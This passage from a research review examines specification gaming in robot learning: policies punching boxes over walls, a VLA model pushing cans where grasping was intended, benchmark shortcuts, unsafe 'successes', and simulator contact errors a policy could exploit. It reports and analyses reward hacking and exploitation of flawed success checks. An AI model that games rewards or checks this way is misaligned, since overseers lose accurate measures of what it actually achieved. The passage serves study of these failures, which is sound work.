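In another of the collection's stories, the researchers did find the cause. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. They watched the arm turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Because training took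 so much longer than in earlier runs, they knew something was wrong before they found the cause.

### Why these cases give no rate

If even one of these reports is accurate, a robot can satisfy a reward in a way its designer did not intend. We can't estimate from the reports how often this happens, because nobody counted the training runs in which it did not. If ten groups send reports to a catalogue, for example, the catalogue looks the same whether 20 groups trained robot arms or 2,000 did.

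*Specification gaming examples in AI* invited only clear hacks, and Lehman and colleagues call their own selection a "greatest hits" collection, so both leave out ordinary results. An unknown number of surprising cases also never reached any list. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers tend to treat such surprises as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on, and that most of the stories then circulate only by word of mouth.

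The people who collected the stories also have different impressions of how common the problem is, though they give no counts. Lehman and colleagues think the most common type of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and poor local optima the usual problem. These views are compatible because Lehman and colleagues compare the problem with other surprises, while Irpan compares it with other training failures.

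The accounts of the table, the hammer and the gripper also include no trial of transferring the behaviour from a simulator to a physical robot, and no controlled comparison to isolate its cause. For Chopra's arm, the obvious comparison would have been to retrain it with the table fixed to the floor and everything else unchanged.

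## Training experiments in which pushing or punching replaced grasping

Two training experiments, from 2019 and 2025, document a learned punch and a learned push in much more detail than the early anecdotes. In both, the researchers published the task, the reward and the training method, and were pleased with what the robot had learned.

### Over the wall and the ditch

Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019), in *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a simulated arm would find solutions they had not expected. They modified FetchSlide, the task with an out-of-reach target, by giving the arm a box to move and a gripper that could open and close, and putting an obstacle in the way. One version had a wall 3 cm high and 1 cm thick, 28 cm from the gripper's starting position. Another had a ditch 2 cm deep and 2.5 cm wide at about the same distance.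 In both, the targets lay beyond the arm's reach, up to 55 cm from the start. A third version kept the wall but spread the targets more widely, so the arm could take the box straight to some of them.

The reward was −1 for each step off target, as in FetchPush, and an episode lasted 60 steps, or 2.76 seconds. Each version trained with hindsight replay for 100 million steps, or about 53 days of continuous movement. The block-pushing policy of Plappert and colleagues had needed about 53 hours.

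Vargas and colleagues expected the arm to learn to throw the box, because a box that slid or rolled towards the target would hit the wall or drop into the ditch. But the arm first learned to press the box hard against the table with its gripper and release it, which made the box spring over the obstacle. The researchers call this punching, and they suggest that it was quicker to learn because throwing takes more dexterity with the gripper. Later in training, the arm also learned to grab the box and throw it.

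The trained arm kept using both throwing and punching. In the wall version, throwing often scored higher than punching, especially for nearby targets, where the wall was in the path of a punched box. The arm was more likely to punch when the target was farther away, but for many targets it did not clearly favor either method. The best episodes scored about −10, and the arm spent about six of those ten steps reaching the box. If a first attempt failed and left the box within reach, the arm tried again. A box that landed beyond the wall but off target was out of reach, so the episode scored −60.

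The equal-return argument implies that the choice between a punch and a throw could depend only on speed and reliability. The box ended up where the designers wanted it, and they called the punch "valuable, creative, and well conceived".

Whether a physical robot could do the same depends on why the box sprang. Vargas and colleagues write that the box was flexible and stored elastic energy when the gripper pressed it. But the only changes to FetchSlide they describe are the obstacles and the targets, and an ordinary box in MuJoCo is rigid. The spring may instead have come from the simulator's contact model. MuJoCo treats contact as a soft constraint and removes an overlap between two bodies over several physics steps, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. If the gripper forced the box slightly into the table, the simulator would push it out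 again on release.

This explanation is an inference, because Vargas and colleagues do not mention soft contacts and Zhou and colleagues did not study this box. Another possible explanation is that the arm pressed on the edge of the box and flicked it away, which can happen with a rigid box and no spring. Replaying the same arm movements with different contact settings and measuring how high the box jumps could test the idea. To clear the wall, the box's underside has to rise 3 cm, which takes an upward speed of at least 0.77 m/s.

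A real rubber box might well jump like this, but a wooden block on a hard table probably would not. Vargas and colleagues ran no physical trials and list simulation quality as a limitation.

### From grasping to pushing

The Fetch arm started with no skills, whereas *SimpleVLA-RL* started with a model that had already learned to grasp from demonstrations. On some tasks, that model stopped grasping.

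The model was a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA built on a language model with seven billion parameters. It picks each action from 256 action tokens, giving each token a probability much as a language model does with words. The tasks came from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots that varies the clutter, lighting, background and table height. For each task, the researchers trained the model to imitate 1,000 demonstrations. They then applied reinforcement learning in 1,000 simulated scenes, rewarding only attempts that passed the benchmark's success check.

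In the task "move can pot", the robot has to put a can next to a pot. In every demonstration the robot grasps the can, moves it and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can across the table to the pot instead. It did much the same in "place A2B left" and "place A2B right", where the robot has to put object A beside object B. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

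| Task | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Move can pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place A2B left | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place A2B right | 28.7% | 37.5% |

The rates come from 100 test scenes per task, none used in training. The version of *SimpleVLA-RL* published at the 2026 ICLR conference gives the same figures for the first two tasks.

The paper documents the pushing with pictures and a description, but does not report how many of the successful attempts were pushes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pushing. A large gain in success rate is not a sign that the model had learned to push. The model improved by 54.0 percentage points at lifting a pot and by 38.6 at picking up two bottles, and pushing would not solve either task. It improved by only 7.8 points on "place A2B left", the smallest gain among the paper's 12 main RoboTwin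 2.0 tasks.

The researchers also call the push "more efficient", but they don't report how many steps it took compared with a grasp. Speed would have affected their reward only when a slower attempt ran out of time.

In a second set of runs, the researchers used 100 demonstrations instead of 1,000. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on "move can pot" from 9.4% to 51.6%, and on the two A2B tasks from 7.8% to 25.0% (left) and 27.2% (right). The researchers do not report whether these models pushed. One might expect more pushes than with 1,000 demonstrations, because a model that is worse at grasping has more to gain from pushing.

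The success check did not prevent the push. Zhou and colleagues note that RoboTwin's checks depend on how far the robot has been told to open its gripper as well as on the object's position. This is presumably to confirm that the robot has let go, but an open gripper at the end does not show that the robot ever held the can.

We also don't know whether the pushes would work on a physical robot. The researchers tested their method on two real arms, with 50 trials for each of four tasks, and the average success rate rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. The results cover stacking bowls, placing an empty cup, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell, though the text of the technical report lists handing over a block instead of placing the cup. The paper doesn't report pushing in any of these tasks. A real can might tip over if the gripper pushed it too high up, or catch on a rough tabletop.

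It is also unclear how the model first came across pushing. My best guess is that it happened during failed grasps. The model failed at "move can pot" 72% of the time after imitation, and in some of those failures the gripper probably knocked the can towards the pot.

Three changes to the training method then made it easier for a rare behaviour to spread. The researchers raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes the model's choices more random. They relaxed the limit on how far one update may raise an action's probability, from a factor of 1.2 to 1.28. They also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, both to save memory and because it might hold back new behaviour. They tested the first two changes separately on another benchmark, where each improved the success rate by 10 to 15 points, but they report no such test of removing the penalty. The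 penalty might have kept the model grasping, but nobody has shown this for these tasks.

### How the update favours the push

*SimpleVLA-RL* uses GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm, with eight attempts at each scene. GRPO computes an advantage for every attempt:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

R is the attempt's own reward, 1 or 0. The update makes every action in that attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

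As an invented example, suppose that six of the eight attempts are grasps and two are pushes. Two of the grasps and both pushes succeed. Four of the eight attempts therefore succeed, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the population standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure has an advantage of −1.

| | Attempts | Successes | Average advantage |
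|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 6 | 2 | (2 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 6 = −0.33 |
| Push | 2 | 2 | (2 × 1) / 2 = +1 |

The update makes grasping less likely because four of the six grasps failed. It does not penalize grasping as such, since the two successful grasps get the same +1 advantage as the pushes. A behaviour's average advantage is its success rate minus the group's success rate, divided by the standard deviation. The update therefore favours any behaviour that succeeds more often than the group, even if the model has rarely tried it.

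Training can penalize grasping more heavily as pushing becomes more common. Suppose a later group has six pushes, all successful, and two grasps, one of them successful. The mean reward is now 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the normalized rewards average +0.38 for the pushes and −1.13 for the grasps. The grasp average is this low because the one failed grasp is compared with seven successes.

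If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and *SimpleVLA-RL* discards the group. If grasps and pushes succeed equally often, say three grasps out of six and one push out of two, the average advantage of each is zero, and the update doesn't consistently favor either. So training favors pushing over grasping only while the model's grasps are less reliable than its pushes. In FetchPickAndPlace, by contrast, a slow grasp scores lower than a quick push even if the grasp never fails.

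The training objective averages over the actions in each attempt, so each action in a short success gets more weight than each action in a long one. This could still favour quick pushes slightly, though the paper does not examine the effect.

The example also simplifies real training. The algorithm does not sort attempts into grasps and pushes, and the two share many actions, such as reaching towards the can.

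### Pushing in later work on VLAs

A later experiment produced a milder change. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained a small network in simulation to add corrections to the actions of a VLA that had learned each task from 30 demonstrations. They left the VLA itself unchanged. On a real arm, with 20 trials per task, the corrections raised the average success rate over five tasks from 42% to 76%.

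Kim and colleagues also saw the real robot do things that were not in the demonstrations, such as turning a cube before grasping it and making a corrective push. This extra contact helped the robot grasp rather than replacing the grasp. One reason may be that the tasks involved lifting and stacking cubes, which a robot cannot do by pushing. Another may be that the training, unlike that of *SimpleVLA-RL*, used a dense reward and learned corrections on top of an unchanged VLA. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows that contact absent from the demonstrations can carry over from simulation to a physical arm.

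Other VLA projects use rewards that favor grasping over pushing. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) gives 0.1 for grasping the object and 0.1 for holding it for a few steps, in addition to 1 for success. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses a sparse reward of 0.2 for the grasp and 1 for the placement. If models trained this way keep grasping, that is weak evidence of what they would do under a reward for success alone.

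### High scores without the expected skill

Success rates alone did not reveal the pushing in RoboTwin, and two 2026 audits show what else success rates can hide. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined five simulated benchmarks. The most popular is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it.

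Jiang and colleagues tested whether a high score on LIBERO shows that a model understands instructions and has broad manipulation skills, as researchers often assume. They built a deliberately simple model with about 90 million parameters. It had an image encoder and a small output network, but no language encoder and no pretraining on large robot datasets. It received a code for the task number in place of the instruction, which works because each benchmark uses a fixed list of instructions.

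| Benchmark | Simple model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal tasks | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN (trained on three scenes, tested on a fourth) | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

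The best published results used for comparison exclude models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, because the simple model is trained only by imitation. The researchers slightly inflated its scores by tuning it for each set of LIBERO tasks and reporting the best of several saved versions. Even so, a model that cannot read comes within a percentage point of those results on three of the four sets. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that a high score is not enough to show that a model has broad skills, not that other high-scoring models lack them.

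They also call this a shortcut, but they mean a way to get a high score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, rather than a behavior like pushing a can. The simple model learned from demonstrations and may well have grasped every object as intended.

In the audit, Jiang and colleagues also checked whether claimed improvements were larger than chance would produce. From the published averages, they could prove statistical significance for only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Many of the other gains may be real, but the averages alone are not enough to tell.

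In a rough version of this check, which treats the results on 100 test scenes before and after training as independent, the 33.1-point gain on "move can pot" is about five times its standard error. The gains on the A2B tasks are only 1.1 and 1.3 times their standard errors. Results for each scene would allow a sharper test, but it is not clear from the published rates that reinforcement learning improved the A2B tasks at all. The model may have switched to pushing on those tasks without becoming much more successful.

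Jiang and colleagues ran two further tests of how closely models fit a benchmark's set-up. In CALVIN, the blocks start in varied positions during training but in fixed positions during the test. When the researchers varied the test positions within the training range, the model X-VLA fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14, and two older models also got worse. For SimplerEnv, they trained a separate small model for each task on 120 simulated demonstrations recorded in conditions very close to the test. Together these models succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, compared with 92 for the much larger X-VLA.

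RoboTwin 2.0 did comparatively well in this audit, although *SimpleVLA-RL* found pushing on the same benchmark. Both results can hold because none of the four tests measures how the robot moved the object. Wider variation in objects and scenes makes it harder to score well by memorizing, but a robot can still push different cans to different pots.

### Successes that break a safety rule

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, did look at what happened during the episode. They kept the tasks and success checks of LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and recorded forces, positions and angles along the way. They then applied up to eight rules to each recording. The rules limit, among other things:

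- contact force, to 200 newtons
- movement of any bystander object (one the task does not involve), to 5 mm
- tilt of a held object, to 15 degrees
- downward slip of a held object, to 2 cm

Other rules cover the robot's joint torque and collisions of the arm with itself. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so the tilt limit does not apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack.

The audit covered 24 models and 22,500 episodes. On LIBERO, 15 models had average success rates above 90%, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of its episodes. In RoboCasa-365, each model broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark that scores the process as well as the result, also notes that a robot may finish its task while hitting a person or pressing too hard on something fragile.

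The rule on bystander objects is the most relevant to indirect shortcuts because it covers a side effect that object-state rewards leave out. Where the rule applied, models broke it in 9.7% of LIBERO episodes and 4.7% of RoboCasa-365 episodes. Bystander objects that a robot pushed out of place typically stayed there for more than 40 control steps, or about two seconds. Excessive forces were more common, occurring in 12.2% of LIBERO episodes and 40.3% of RoboCasa-365 episodes, but usually lasted only one to four steps.

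Reinforcement learning does not explain all of this behavior, because most of the models learned only by imitation. Of the 15 high-scoring models on LIBERO, the two trained with reinforcement learning kept to the rules in 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes, and the other 13 averaged about 79%. This small gap is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, since it rests on only two such models, built on different base models.

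Some of the tasks may also be hard to do within the rules. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every model broke a rule. Fan and colleagues note that this could be a problem with the task or the rule, and that their results do not show the violations were unavoidable.

The percentages depend heavily on the limits chosen. Lowering the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons reduces the average share of safe episodes on LIBERO from 78.1% to 60.9%, while raising it to 500 newtons increases the share to 87.0%. Allowing bystander objects to move 50 mm gives a safe share of 84.5%. MuJoCo's contact forces are also not fully reliable, particularly in brief impacts. When Fan and colleagues ignored forces that lasted for only one control step, the high-scoring LIBERO models still broke a rule in 10% to 22% of episodes. The finding that many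 successes are unsafe therefore holds, but the rates are approximate.

Fan and colleagues provide a little evidence from a physical robot. In a pilot with a small arm, the SO-101, they judged two kinds of violation from video and found that 4 of 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

They also tested whether the safety labels could improve a model. From 1,600 recorded episodes of the VLA π0.5, they made 607 pairs, each with one safe success and one unsafe success from the same starting position, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. Over three training runs, the average share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Training with a reward based only on success could not have produced this preference, because both episodes in each pair would receive the same reward.

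None of the eight rules forbids pushing the target object, so a robot that gently slides a can to the pot without touching anything else would count as both successful and safe. To detect this shortcut, an audit would have to record whether the gripper ever held the can. Vargas and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they changed their software to log each time the arm grabbed the box and each time it moved the box without grabbing it.

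## Overlapping bodies and other contact errors in simulators

*SafeVLA-Bench* and the audit by Jiang and colleagues treated the simulated physics as correct, but simulated solids can overlap, which real solids cannot do. Roboticists call this interpenetration, and the way a simulator corrects it can determine whether an episode succeeds. A robot can succeed by forcing a peg through the wall around a hole, or fail because the simulator throws a correctly placed can out of a basket.

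### How a simulator finds a contact

A physics engine moves the scene forward in short steps, 2 ms long in LIBERO and 4 ms in RoboTwin. At each step, it first finds which bodies are in contact. Checking every pair in detail would take too long, so it begins with faster tests. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* documentation, MuJoCo sorts the bodies along an axis, compares simple boxes drawn around their parts and discards pairs that are too far apart to touch. It then computes the distance between the surfaces of each remaining pair. The distance is positive if there is a gap, zero if the bodies just touch and negative if they overlap.

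The detailed check normally works on convex shapes, which have no hollows or dents, so a designer has to build a hollow object from convex pieces. Zhou and colleagues studied a RoboTwin basket made of 54 such pieces and a can made of 22. RoboTwin runs on NVIDIA's PhysX engine. Both PhysX and MuJoCo find the closest points of two pieces with the GJK algorithm, named after its inventors Gilbert, Johnson and Keerthi.

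Overlaps arise partly because the engine checks positions only once per step. In RoboTwin, an object moving at 1 m/s travels 4 mm between two checks, so it could enter a wall before any force acts on it. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that PhysX reduces this problem by computing contacts before bodies touch, by default once they come within 4 cm of each other. A very fast object can still pass through a thin wall, an error known as tunnelling, unless the designer switches on an extra check for fast-moving bodies. Crowded scenes can also cause errors because the engine limits the number of contacts per frame. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* warns that the default limit may be too low when the engine runs on a graphics processor, and advises raising it if collisions look wrong.

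### How it pushes overlapping bodies apart

To apply its soft contact constraint, which acts over several steps, MuJoCo first computes the acceleration that would close the overlap:

a_ref = −b·v − k·r

Here r is the distance between the surfaces, v is the rate at which that distance changes, k is a stiffness and b is a damping. This is the formula for a damped spring. The actual acceleration at the contact is then roughly

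a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free

where a_free is the acceleration the bodies would have without the contact, and d, the impedance, lies between 0 and 1. The closer d is to 1, the harder the contact.

MuJoCo does not allow a perfectly hard contact (d = 1), so it can always compute the contact force from the motion. This would be impossible with a perfectly rigid wall, because a hand pressing on it would stay still however hard it pressed. According to the documentation, softness is also realistic, since all physical materials give a little.

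The stiffness and damping follow from a time constant. Its default is 0.02 s, according to *MuJoCo Integration*, a guide for Newton, another simulator that can use MuJoCo's solver. If a 20 mm overlap closes in about 20 ms, the bodies separate at about 1 m/s. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.05 m/s when they started a simulated can 20 mm deep in the floor of its basket.

PhysX corrects an overlap much faster. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* warns that bodies which start out overlapping "may explode", because the engine tries to resolve the whole overlap in one step. Closing a 20 mm overlap in one 4 ms step takes a speed of 5 m/s, and the can in the same test left at 4.20 m/s. It hardly moved when the overlap was 10 mm or less. NVIDIA's remedy is to cap the speed with a parameter called the maximum depenetration velocity. With a limit of 1 m/s, the engine can close at most 4 mm per step, so a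 20 mm overlap takes at least five steps.

Zhou and colleagues also placed the can in the basket at 300 poses with no robot in the scene. In most of these poses, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
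| PhysX, limit of 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, limit of 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

The settings matter as much as the choice of engine, since MuJoCo threw far more cans with a shorter time constant. In this test, PhysX still threw the can in 90% of poses with more position and velocity iterations, and the exit speed almost doubled to 16.78 m/s. NVIDIA suggests that extra solver iterations may help because they reduce the energy that the correction adds.

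Correcting overlaps gently also has a drawback, because the more slowly an engine separates two bodies, the further a robot can drive one into the other by pushing steadily.

### What a policy can gain from an overlap

A policy can benefit from overlap between bodies when it inserts a peg into a hole. If the hole is 0.5 mm wider than the peg, a centred peg has 0.25 mm to spare on each side. A peg that is 1 mm off centre would hit the rim of a real hole and stop, and the robot would have to search for the opening. In a simulator, if the robot can push the peg 0.75 mm into the wall, the peg can slide straight in. A reward based on the peg's position is the same with or without the search, so it doesn't train the policy to search.

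A policy could also gain speed from an overlap, as may have happened when the box sprang over a wall in the experiment by Vargas and colleagues.

### Four training rules for inserting a peg

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested a way to discourage solutions that rely on false overlaps between bodies. They write that these overlaps are unavoidable in simulators of this kind, and that a robot can exploit them to raise its reward with behaviour unlikely to work in reality. They trained a simulated Franka arm to insert round and rectangular pegs, 8 to 16 mm across, into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm.

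Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, measures the overlap in every episode. The software samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg, finds those that lie inside the wall of the socket, and records the greatest depth, d. Tang and colleagues compared four ways of using this number in training:

| Rule | Episodes with d above 1 mm | Episodes with d below 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Count in full | Count in full |
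| Filter only | Ignored | Count in full |
| Weight only | Weighted | Weighted |
| Filter and weight | Ignored | Weighted |

The weight multiplies the return of the whole episode:

w = 1 − tanh(d/e)

where e is a fixed scale. An episode without overlap has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.54 when d is half of e, to 0.24 when d equals e, and to 0.04 when d is twice e.

Multiplying the return like this works as a penalty only if returns are positive. The main reward in *IndustReal* is the negative logarithm of the peg's average distance from its goal position, which is positive for small distances. Under FetchPush's reward of −1 per step, the same weight would raise a failed episode's return from −50 to −12 at d = e, so the robot would get a higher return by driving the block into something.

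Tang and colleagues tested each trained policy in simulation with 5 random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They calculated success rates under several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit. The policy trained with both filter and weight succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit. The policies trained with the other three rules never succeeded in more than 40%.

The unrestricted baseline scored below 40% even when insertions with deep overlaps counted as successes, so the soft walls did not make the task easy. They may have hindered training, because an arm that presses the peg into the rim earns more reward for bringing it closer to the goal, without getting it into the hole. If so, the baseline was stuck in a poor local optimum created by a simulator error. The experiment is good evidence that the combined rule improves training, but it does not show how much of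 the baseline's behaviour was exploitation.

Another reason for some caution is that the five seeds, as Tang and colleagues describe them, varied the tests and not the training. The 5,000 trials therefore give a precise score for each policy, but training the policies again might change the scores. Still, a gap of about 45 points seems unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Why ignoring bad episodes was not enough

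The paper does not explain why the filter failed when used alone, but the way it works suggests one reason. Tang and colleagues used PPO, a common algorithm that makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher return than expected and less likely if they lead to a lower one. A deep overlap with a low return would therefore teach the policy to avoid such overlaps. If the filter removes the episode, the policy can't learn from it and may go on producing deep overlaps.

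The filter also treats all overlaps below 1 mm alike, so an insertion with an overlap of 0.9 mm counts as much as a clean one, although 0.9 mm is more than the entire clearance of the hole. With weighting, an insertion counts less the larger its overlap. If e were 1 mm, the weight would be 0.28 for an overlap of 0.9 mm and 0.90 for one of 0.1 mm.

The failure of weighting alone is harder to explain, because that rule does give deep overlaps a low return. Perhaps nearly all early attempts overlapped deeply, and their tiny returns obscured the few good ones. Logging the overlap depth throughout training could test this.

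Unlike constraints drawn from real data, the combined rule needs no recordings of real robots. Tang and colleagues then ran their policies on a physical Franka arm. The arm fully inserted pegs in 46 of 60 trials and gears in 37 of 40. Almost all the failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. These results show that a policy trained this way can transfer to a real robot. However, no policy trained without the overlap rule ran on the real arm, so it is unclear whether that rule was responsible.

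### A can that left its basket at 22 m/s

The October 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues looked at overlaps during testing instead of training. One of the models, LingBot-VA, predicts future video together with the robot's actions. In one RoboTwin episode, it placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

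Zhou and colleagues call it a contact artifact when an object that is touching something suddenly moves and neither a push from the robot nor gravity can explain the motion. The launch is over within one physics step, too quickly for a video to reveal the cause, so their tool, SimuGuard, records every step. It flags an object that has just touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, and then travels at least 4 cm within about a quarter of a second.

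Some ordinary events also meet these conditions, so SimuGuard makes two further checks. It compares the object's speed with the speed of free fall from the same height to rule out falls. An object that has dropped 10 cm should reach 1.4 m/s, and the tool flags it only above 2.1 m/s. It also discards cases in which the robot moved the object indirectly, for example by shoving a basket with bread in it. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible. They also reviewed 20 deliberately difficult clips with no confirmed artifact and judged none of them implausible. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so on those benchmarks the tool can only select episodes for a person to check.

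SimuGuard can also replay an episode exactly. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step, which reproduces every position to the last bit. Restoring a saved state halfway through is not exact, because PhysX cannot fully restore its contact data, and positions drift by millimetres or centimetres. With an exact replay, Zhou and colleagues could change a single setting just before the artifact and see whether the outcome changed.

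In a test of LingBot-VA on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, artifacts were most common in five tasks that involve putting an object into a thin-walled container, such as a can into a basket or one bowl into another. The model failed 44 of 260 episodes on these five tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one.

### An overlap that did not exist

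In the can task, the overlaps that PhysX reported between the can and the basket were usually false, rather than the result of the robot pressing the can into the basket. The reported overlap had a median depth of 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces involved were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it.

They traced the error to a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. The GJK algorithm uses small triangles to narrow down its search for the closest points, and PhysX rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c as too small if

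|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm already falls below this threshold, and the pieces of a thin basket wall produce triangles of about that size. The search then stops early with the wrong points. PhysX takes the far side of the wall for the near side, and reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap. Removing 21.5 mm in one step takes 5.4 m/s, not far from the typical change in the can's velocity of 4.36 m/s.

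PhysX 5.4.0 has a much smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects such a triangle only if its two sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues put this one number into RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and reran LingBot-VA on the five tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before the repair. Episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0.

The improvement in this model's success rate is less certain than the disappearance of the artifacts. Of the 83 starting scenes that both versions scored, 8 succeeded only after the repair and 2 only before it. If the repair had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The evidence from a second model, HyVLA, is stronger. It succeeded in 290 of 300 episodes after the repair and 269 before it. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed, with 719 successes in 780 episodes after the repair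 and 721 before it.

NVIDIA's speed limit is a cruder fix because it affects ordinary contacts as well as false ones. When Zhou and colleagues applied a 1 m/s limit throughout each episode, LingBot-VA got better at putting cans in baskets, but its successes on a similar task with other objects fell from 18 to 10 out of 20.

The error also affected comparisons between models. HyVLA ranked first of five models on these tasks in the original RoboTwin, but fourth on a real two-armed robot. After the repair, the simulated ranking matched the real one except for a tie at the top. However, each model had only 30 real trials, and HyVLA was one success behind the third-place model.

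### Successes with artifacts and objects that stick

Artifacts can also occur in successful episodes. LingBot-VA had 19 of these on the five tasks, including 16 in the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 19 episodes, applying the speed limit to the thrown object for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, and 10 then failed. Of the 40 failures with an artifact, 21 succeeded on replay. Together, the changed outcomes raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%.

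The 10 reversals do not prove that the artifact helped the robot. A replay repeats the recorded movements, including any the robot made in response to the thrown can. If the can stays where it was during the replay, a later movement meant to pick it up from somewhere else may knock it over.

On RoboLab, Zhou and colleagues found objects that stuck to an open gripper. They flagged an episode if an object was touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened and then moved at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. They flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes this way. They checked 20 of the clips by eye, and in 10 of them the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. The cause is unknown, and the repaired threshold does not address it. A policy trained to raise an object could exploit this error by lifting the object without closing its fingers. The two models tested showed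 no sign of doing so, since only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes succeeded.

Artifacts were rarer and slower in the two benchmarks that use MuJoCo. They occurred in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes, and never above 1.6 m/s. MuJoCo still produces some false overlaps. In one LIBERO episode, it calculated that a mug was 242.8 mm deep in part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. LIBERO also has real overlaps in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states, where objects lie partly inside the floor or the table, by as much as 37.7 mm. These objects jump out and come to rest before the robot moves, so the effect on the score is small.

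### Exploited errors and accidental ones

Repairing the RoboTwin simulator raised both models' scores, whereas it should have lowered them if the models had learned to exploit its errors. Its artifacts mostly affected robots that had done the task properly. In 38 of the 40 flagged clips from the can task, the engineers judged that the robot had acted sensibly until the artifact occurred.

RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations support this reading. The script uses the exact position of every object and does not learn from rewards, so it cannot have learned to exploit anything. Its demonstrations of the can task still had artifacts in 18 of 60 episodes before the repair, and in only 1 of 60 after it. LingBot-VA's rate before the repair was 37 of 90, and the difference from the script could be due to chance.

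An accidental error could still shape what a policy learns if the same simulator supplied the reinforcement learning reward. A correct placement that ended with the can on the floor would receive no reward, making those actions less likely after training, while a throw that happened to land in the basket would receive full reward. The pushing that *SimpleVLA-RL* found on RoboTwin probably did not depend on this error. LingBot-VA had no artifacts in 120 episodes of the same three tasks, none of which uses a container. However, a model that pushes objects may make different contacts.

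A better threshold also does nothing about real overlaps, which a robot could create by pressing hard. Zhou and colleagues ran a standard test in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. With either threshold, the cubes in PhysX overlapped by up to 32 mm and the light cube shot away at 63 m/s. The cubes came to rest normally in Rigid IPC, an engine that guarantees no step ends with two bodies overlapping.

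## Reward terms and task changes that rule out a shortcut

Even in an accurate simulator, a robot arm can push a can that its designer wanted it to lift, because pushing obeys real physics. To prevent this, the designer has to change the success criterion, the intermediate rewards or the scene.

### Counting success only while the hand holds the object

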